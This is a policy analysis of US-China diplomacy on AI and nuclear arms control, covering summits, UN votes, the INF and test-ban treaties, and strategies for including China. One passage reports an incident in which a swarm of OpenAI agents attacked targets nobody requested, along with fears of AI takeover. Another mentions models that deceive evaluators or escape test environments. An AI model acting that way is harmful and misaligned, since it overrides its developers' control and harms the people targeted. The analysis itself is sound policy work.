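According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit organisation, on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said neither country should have illusions about their differences on AI.

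Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The published accounts differ far more than they did in September. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as adding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

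Trump, by contrast, said on the day of the meeting that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, Reuters reported. The next day, at the White House, he said that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

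China's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails or military decisions. It records Xi's proposal to Trump that the two countries work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not present this as a joint position.

VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Bessent's account may still be right, since Xi's general principle would also cover military AI. But both governments included the Lima statement in their readouts, while only one side has reported this understanding. China could later deny agreeing to it without contradicting anything it has published.

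The differences matter when applied to particular cases.

| Case | Lima statement, 2024 | Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Xi's principle in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear weapon by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software wrongly reports an attack, and a president orders retaliation | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| A drone picks its own targets in a battle that commanders began | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
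| A company's AI agent escapes its developer's control | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", so it is unclear whether a person would have to approve the drone's target. The first wording would require that approval, while under the second a person would need only to start the battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their adversaries, which gives them a reason to resist a strict definition. The American armed forces have the same incentive.

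The next round of the dialogue was due within days. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in November that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were again using the trade talks to prepare for it. It is not clear whether the meeting took place.

### The multilateral record

Outside their bilateral talks, China and the United States have faced many of the same choices on AI. The table lists the main ones since 2023, with UN General Assembly votes given as for, against and abstaining. The Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

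| Date | Agreement or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Signed | Signed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (152–4–11) | For | Abstained |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | Signed | Did not sign |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
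| December 2024 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (166–3–15) | For | Abstained |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (164–6–7) | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN scientific panel on AI (117–2–2) | Against | For |
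| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign | Did not sign |

**Civilian AI.** At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep talking and to cooperate on research. China was able to sign because Britain had invited it, over the objections of some British politicians. Six months later in Seoul, ministers agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign that statement. It also has no seat in the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States launched with nine other members in November 2024, though this was not China's choice.

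**Military AI.** The Hague call to action contained few demands, and both the United States and China backed it. At the same summit the United States put forward its own declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have since endorsed, but China has not. About 60 states supported the Seoul blueprint of 2024, which called for human control over both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the actions that inform it. China declined to support it, but two months later agreed with Biden in Lima on a narrower version that covered only the decision. The difference in wording may explain this, as may the setting, since American allies had organised the Seoul summit, while in Lima China was negotiating as one of two equals. At A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, Reuters reported, and neither the United States nor China did.

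Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties, including China, the United States and Russia, adopted guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A group of experts, which works by consensus, then had until the treaty's review conference in late 2026 to draft the elements of a possible new agreement.

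Supporters of a ban took the matter to the General Assembly because it votes by majority. China told the experts in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development, and it has abstained on each of the three resolutions. Abstaining lets it avoid opposing a cause popular with developing countries without accepting pressure to negotiate. The United States voted in favor under Biden but against under Trump, alongside Russia, North Korea and Israel.

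In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It called on nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies that keep command systems using AI under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China did not support it either, although Washington and Beijing had both accepted the principle of human control in their Lima statement a year earlier. The resolution went beyond that statement by asking states to publish their policies, and China has long resisted such disclosure about its nuclear forces.

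In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel in February 2026, and American diplomats called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. All 193 member states met in Geneva that summer for the dialogue's first session, where they had the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

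### What China seeks and what it declines

China's main demand is that the UN should have the central role. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated it on 28 September 2026, days after the Washington summit, and called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone. Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries that want access to AI more than limits on it. China therefore expects a sympathetic majority there, which it would not find in a group of wealthy democracies.

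China also calls for wider access to AI. According to Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), Xi said in Washington that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI rather than put up barriers. In July 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which passed by consensus with the United States among its more than 140 co-sponsors. Four months earlier, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI. The resolutions suited both governments because they placed no restraints on either.

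China has also proposed an international institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would likely be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at the city's World AI Conference in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, Asia Times reports.

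In November 2026, nine countries signed an agreement with the United States on AI supply chains. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service. The objection is consistent with China's wish for access to American chips. It would be more convincing if China could show that its own organisation will be open to rivals on equal terms.

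China has joined most general statements on AI. It stays out mainly of texts that would define military uses, set risk thresholds or call for governments to publish doctrine, so it declines less than its critics often suggest. This resembles its record on older weapons, except that staying outside the military AI texts no longer isolates China. After the A Coruña meeting, the United States and 48 other governments that had attended were in the same position.

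China's support for a text depends on the venue as well as the content. China prefers to work through the UN, yet it abstained on the UN's autonomous weapons resolutions. It has been cautious in every forum about texts that would affect military forces.

### Why the United States also stays out

Under Biden, the United States signed nearly everything in the table that it was asked to sign. It has refused most such requests since January 2025. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote after the September 2026 deal with China that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", on the trip that produced his joint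 guardrails with Xi. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' messages.

These positions are consistent if the administration's objection is to bodies in which other countries could outvote or inspect it. A bilateral deal carries no such risk, and Washington can drop it at will. In the interview on Shenzhen, Bessent also said that US laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. A country that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept common limits, though it still benefits from a warning channel.

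In February 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, a general text with more than 80 signatories. But the United States has refused to join other efforts, which has made China look like the more cooperative of the two in civilian forums. China's support for the UN dialogue commits it only to attending and talking, and the dialogue has no power to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

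### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

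The Call is more useful than its list of countries suggests because several leading American laboratories signed it, promising things that their own government has not. There is no comparable way to get promises from Chinese laboratories. None of the ten companies named in reports on the Call is known to be Chinese, and Beijing could discourage its companies from signing a text it had no part in writing.

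Britain is trying to include both the United States and China in an agreement on AI. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Both countries belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact. The United States has already asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan.

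Burnham's four subjects differ in difficulty. Xi, in Shenzhen, and Bessent, in his earlier speech, both supported human oversight, at least in words, and China has made beneficial use its own theme. Disclosure of incidents could build on the channel the two countries agreed on in September, once they decide what counts as an incident. Independent checks are the hardest, because China would have to admit outsiders to its laboratories and the United States would have to accept the kind of international supervision that Kratsios rejects.

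## The case for including China, premise by premise

Many officials and researchers think that agreements on nuclear weapons and AI should include China. Their argument has five premises.

1. Some technologies endanger every state, whoever builds them.
2. China is one of the few states that can create the danger, so rules without it leave much of the danger in place.
3. China would accept terms worth having.
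4. China would keep those terms, or others would see a breach in time to respond.
5. The price of including China, in concessions, delay and weaker terms, is smaller than the gain.

The argument fails if any premise is false, and the evidence for each differs between nuclear weapons and AI.

### Dangers that do not depend on the builder

Fallout from nuclear tests clearly illustrates the first premise. When China exploded a bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1980, the radioactive cloud drifted over the west coast of the United States, according to *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test* (Benton, 2023). A Chinese missile is different, because it threatens Americans but protects China.

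With AI, the closest parallel to fallout is a system that its developer cannot control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years, which, like Amodei's timeline, is a personal judgement.

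Amodei also raises the main objection, that it matters a great deal who builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese leadership in AI would allow automated repression on a huge scale.

That objection is right about repression and military advantage, where the two governments are opponents. It is weaker on loss of control, since the incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company. Chinese regulators also worry about loss of control. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a Chinese standards committee's AI safety framework names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The first premise therefore holds for accidents and loss of control, but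 not for everything Washington fears from Chinese AI.

### What rules without China would leave out

The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times. Rules that bound everyone except China would cover about 85 per cent of that capacity. That would be enough if each developer added to the danger in proportion to its computing power, but not if a single escaped system could cause a catastrophe.

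American companies could also slow down by themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But Anthropic estimates the American lead at "at least several months", and a one-sided slowdown would use up that lead if Chinese developers kept going. Anthropic has also argued that a real pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop and verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also concludes that a unilateral slowdown would fail.

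Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run without the original safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, cites a US government test of how models respond to plainly malicious requests when the user tries a common method of evading safeguards. A 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Open models can also help defenders. Roytburg reports that the head of Hugging Face told the Security Council his team had fought off its attackers with an open Chinese model after American models refused to help.

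Two older treaties show what can happen when governments make rules without China.

#### The INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that carried several warheads and could strike Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American missiles in Europe while seeking a treaty. Talks progressed only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The treaty, signed in December 1987, covered both nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

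The INF Treaty did not bind China, which built the same class of missile in large numbers. A US congressional commission counted more than 2,000 Chinese ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95 per cent of which would have broken the treaty had China been a party, according to The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF*. Russian officials had complained since the mid-2000s that they could not have weapons that neighbours such as China were fielding. In October 2007 Russia and the United States called on all other states to renounce these missiles. By the commission's later count, China would have had to scrap about 1,900 missiles, while Russia and the United States had none left to give up in return.

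The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and by 2017 said that Russia had deployed the missile. US intelligence later said that Russia had developed the missile by combining two kinds of legal test, long flights from a fixed launcher and short flights from a mobile one. President Trump cited both Russia's breach and China's missiles when he announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty. The day after the United States left the treaty in August 2019, defense secretary Mark Esper said he favoured placing missiles of the kind it had banned in Asia.

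Officials and analysts disagree about how much China's absence from the INF Treaty mattered. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said that the treaty belonged to "a bi-polar world", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty Is Outdated*. John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, had argued in 2014 for leaving, partly because of China. That year another former official, Stephen Rademaker, warned Congress that Russia wanted the treaty to end and might see an American exit as a reward, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China's nuclear policy, objected that the treaty's purpose had been to protect Western Europe.

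Kulacki was right about the treaty's purpose, and China's missiles could not reach Western Europe. For about 25 years the treaty removed the danger it addressed. But China's absence gave both members a reason to want to leave, and Russia's breach gave Washington the opportunity. China's membership would have removed their shared reason to leave, though Russia might still have cheated.

The end of the INF Treaty was also a loss for China. In *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* (2018), the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao wrote that such agreements had restrained the United States and Russia while China built freely. He reported that Chinese strategists feared new American missiles near their coast and thought these would compel China to build up its nuclear forces. China began its new silo fields in 2020, which fits that forecast, but projects of that size take years to plan, so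 the end of the treaty is unlikely to be the whole cause.

#### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days in Moscow in July 1963 to agree on the text of this treaty. The treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, allowed only underground tests, and more than 100 other states signed it within months. China denounced it as a fraud and proposed a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons instead. Beijing had reason to feel targeted, because President Kennedy hoped that the treaty would hinder China's first bomb. He also told his negotiator to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to prevent the bomb, but Khrushchev was not interested.

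China tested its first bomb 14 months after the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed, and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. By 1996 it had conducted 47 tests, 23 of them above ground, according to Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests*. Its tests up to 1980 released about 22.8 megatons, nearly all in the atmosphere, compared with roughly 400 megatons from earlier American and Soviet atmospheric tests. The treaty therefore ended the largest source of fallout without China, although it did not stop China from acquiring nuclear weapons. No member left because of the Chinese tests.

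China's test of October 1980 was the last atmospheric nuclear test by any country. Premier Zhao Ziyang announced in March 1986 that China would conduct no more of them, though it never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France, which also stayed out of the treaty, had stopped in 1974 after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. Similar pressure may have affected China, which was then the only country still testing above ground. Stopping had also become easier for China because it had been testing underground since 1969.

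The second premise therefore holds for some dangers more than others. Fallout adds up, so an agreement among the largest polluters removed most of it. Missiles in Asia changed the balance between rivals, so a state outside the treaty could give members less reason to stay. An uncontrolled AI system could come from any capable developer, so leaving out even one would matter.

### "China must join" and "China must not be able to undo it"

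People who say that an agreement needs China may mean that it would be worthless without China's signature, or only that China must not be able to wreck it from outside. The two claims lead to different treaties.

| | China must join | China must not be able to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules take effect | After China ratifies | When the first members ratify |
| If China refuses | There is no agreement | Members keep the rules or adjust them |
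| China's bargaining power | A veto | Smaller, since the others go ahead |
| Example | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| Where it fits best | Dangers that one state alone could cause | Dangers that add up |

Scher and colleagues' proposal to halt work on superhuman AI is a "must join" proposal because it relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The campaign group Pause AI also wants a treaty that China signs, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The comprehensive nuclear test ban shows the risk of requiring particular states to join. Any of the 44 states that must ratify it can block it, and after about 30 years it is still not in force.

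Naval treaties of the 1930s show how an agreement can allow for a rival that hasn't joined. The London treaty of 1930 let a member exceed its limits if a non-member's new warships threatened its security. A successor treaty had a similar clause, and in 1938 its members used it to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because Japan would not reveal its plans. An American-Russian treaty could likewise raise both countries' limits if China's stockpile passed 1,000 warheads. The two governments would first have to agree on how many warheads China had, a number it keeps secret. Russia would also worry that the extra American warheads might be aimed at Russia.

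A small group can write rules faster, but states left out of the drafting may see the result as aimed at them. Three governments were able to settle the 1963 test ban quickly and open it to everyone afterwards, but China saw it as aimed at China. Dozens of states negotiated the comprehensive test ban, which gave it broader support but also let more governments insist on conditions.

### Whether China would accept terms worth having

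China currently refuses to discuss limits on its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Zhao found that the difficulty went deeper than any one condition. Many Chinese strategists saw arms control as power politics, and some believed that Washington and Moscow had long been secretly preparing to leave the INF Treaty. He called this scepticism a fundamental barrier to including China in a multilateral treaty, and urged Beijing to consider whether cooperation might serve its security better than accumulating weapons.

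In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development while preserving the American lead through measures that included blocking chip sales to China. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the proposal on 14 September, a spokesman criticised "threat narratives" and "vicious competition". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the ministry had responded to the framing and had not taken a position on any particular way of slowing down. He expects Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of such proposals.

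China might therefore accept limits that did not make its inferiority permanent. Amodei told the Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises. Because China already belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, it could probably sign that ban, but the ban would add little without checks, which China usually resists.

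The third premise also requires an American government that wants to agree on terms. Roytburg reports that on the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and called for keeping AI under human control.

### Whether others would see a breach in time

Liang describes critics' main example, the accusation that China tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020 despite having signed the test ban. The public evidence does not settle whether it did. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, doubts that any country could muffle a nuclear test in total secrecy, because it would have to keep the cavity stable and contain the radioactive gases while the United States monitored it with sensors. But part of its argument concerns explosions above 10 kilotons, and the United States alleges that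 China prepared for tests of only hundreds of tons, which would be much easier to hide.

Detecting a breach also does not guarantee that it will be corrected. The United States publicly identified Russia's INF violation in 2014, and five years of protests, meetings and sanctions did not reverse it. Russia was a member of the treaty, so membership alone does not ensure compliance.

The time available to catch a violation depends on the technology. If China secretly built 100 extra warheads a year, it would take about 30 years to close today's gap with the American stockpile, so even slow detection would leave time to respond. There is much less time with AI, because a very large data centre can train a model past the European Union's threshold in about two days, and the owner could copy the finished model before inspectors arrived. The fourth premise can therefore hold for nuclear weapons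 even if inspections are imperfect, but for AI it requires checks that work before or during training, which researchers have not yet finished developing.

### Weighing the price

A simple calculation shows how the last three premises interact. Suppose the United States tries to bring China into an agreement. The attempt is worthwhile if

s × [kG − (1 − k)L − D] > U.

Here s is the chance that China signs, and k is the chance that it then complies or that others catch a breach in time. G is the gain from a working agreement, and L is the loss if China cheats undetected. D is the harm to Washington from concessions it makes only once China signs, such as relaxed export controls. U is the harm to Washington whether or not China signs, such as delay.

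With invented values of s = 0.3, k = 0.8, G = 100, L = 50 and D = 30, the left side is 12, so Washington should give up no more than 12 in advance. If k falls to 0.5, the left side is negative, and the attempt is not worth making even if Washington gives up nothing in advance. Better verification can therefore matter more than a larger concession.

When New START lapsed in 2026, the United States gave up limits on Russia without getting any on China. Devyatkin, writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, considers that a major loss. Schneider thinks the limits harmed the United States, so he sees no loss. Which of them is right depends more on the value of limiting Russia than on anything China does.

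Timing also affects how much Washington gives up by making AI concessions. Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Relaxing them only as China carried out an agreement would count towards D. Relaxing them early as a gesture of goodwill would count towards U, and Washington could not take back the chips already delivered.

### The rival strategies

Governments could also pursue one of five other strategies, each of which makes a prediction that events could contradict.

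| Strategy | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russia deal first | Restraint by the two largest arsenals makes China readier to talk | China keeps building and refuses talks after real cuts |
| US-China deal first | China accepts mutual limits if refusing is costly | China retaliates and still refuses |
| Coalition without China, with export controls | The American lead grows and China becomes readier to discuss safety | China catches up, or leaves the talks over the controls |
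| Technical or military superiority | Rivals stop competing or accept better terms | Rivals build faster in response |
| Mutual deterrence over AI | Fear of sabotage stops either side from seeking dominance | One side gets ahead unseen, or sabotage leads to war |

Devyatkin argues that the United States should first agree limits with Russia, because they would be cheaper than an arms race, make three-way talks easier and give Moscow less reason to coordinate its nuclear plans with Beijing. The record so far is discouraging, because China's build-up began while New START's ceilings were in force. But those ceilings left the two arsenals several times larger than China's, and nobody has tried the deep cuts that Beijing asks for. Putin warned that American interceptors in space could nullify his offer to keep the limits, so a deal with Russia might also stall over missile defence.

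**Starting with a US-China deal** suits AI better than nuclear weapons. The two countries have about 90 per cent of AI computing capacity, but a nuclear deal between them would leave out Russia, which has the largest stockpile. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), argues that China will never accept permanent second place and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. China could answer trade threats by withholding critical minerals.

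**A coalition without China.** Anthropic believes that tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that safety talks with China go best when that lead is large. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor the United States could control.

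The two countries held their first AI dialogue under Trump while the controls were in place, which supports Anthropic's view, although in 2024 Chinese officials had tied progress to removing them. A coalition's rules would also have limited reach. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes Amodei's June proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models from the market. This power could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but could not stop China from building it. China has meanwhile founded its own AI organisation with 29 countries. One of them, Pakistan, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others.

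**Superiority.** The INF Treaty is good evidence for negotiating from strength, because the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its SS-20s after NATO had deployed missiles of its own. But the talks faltered during those deployments and needed a new Soviet leader to succeed. China expanded its arsenal while the American one was many times larger, which is evidence against the claim that superiority discourages competitors. Schneider wants to load more American warheads mainly to deter simultaneous attacks on Taiwan and NATO. That doesn't require China to stop building, so the growth of China's arsenal alone would not refute him.

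**Mutual deterrence.** In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. This arrangement would not require a treaty or trust. But nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable, whereas this kind of deterrence would require states to recognise a dangerous AI project before it succeeded. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have said which projects would provoke sabotage. Better training methods could also produce a dangerous model without a large new data centre for the other side to notice.

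Several American proposals combine these strategies. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power while developing ways to verify an agreement. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, also recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. This approach depends on China continuing to talk while Washington tries to widen its lead. If Salib and Goldstein are right, Beijing will sign a serious limit only when it no longer expects the limit to keep it behind.
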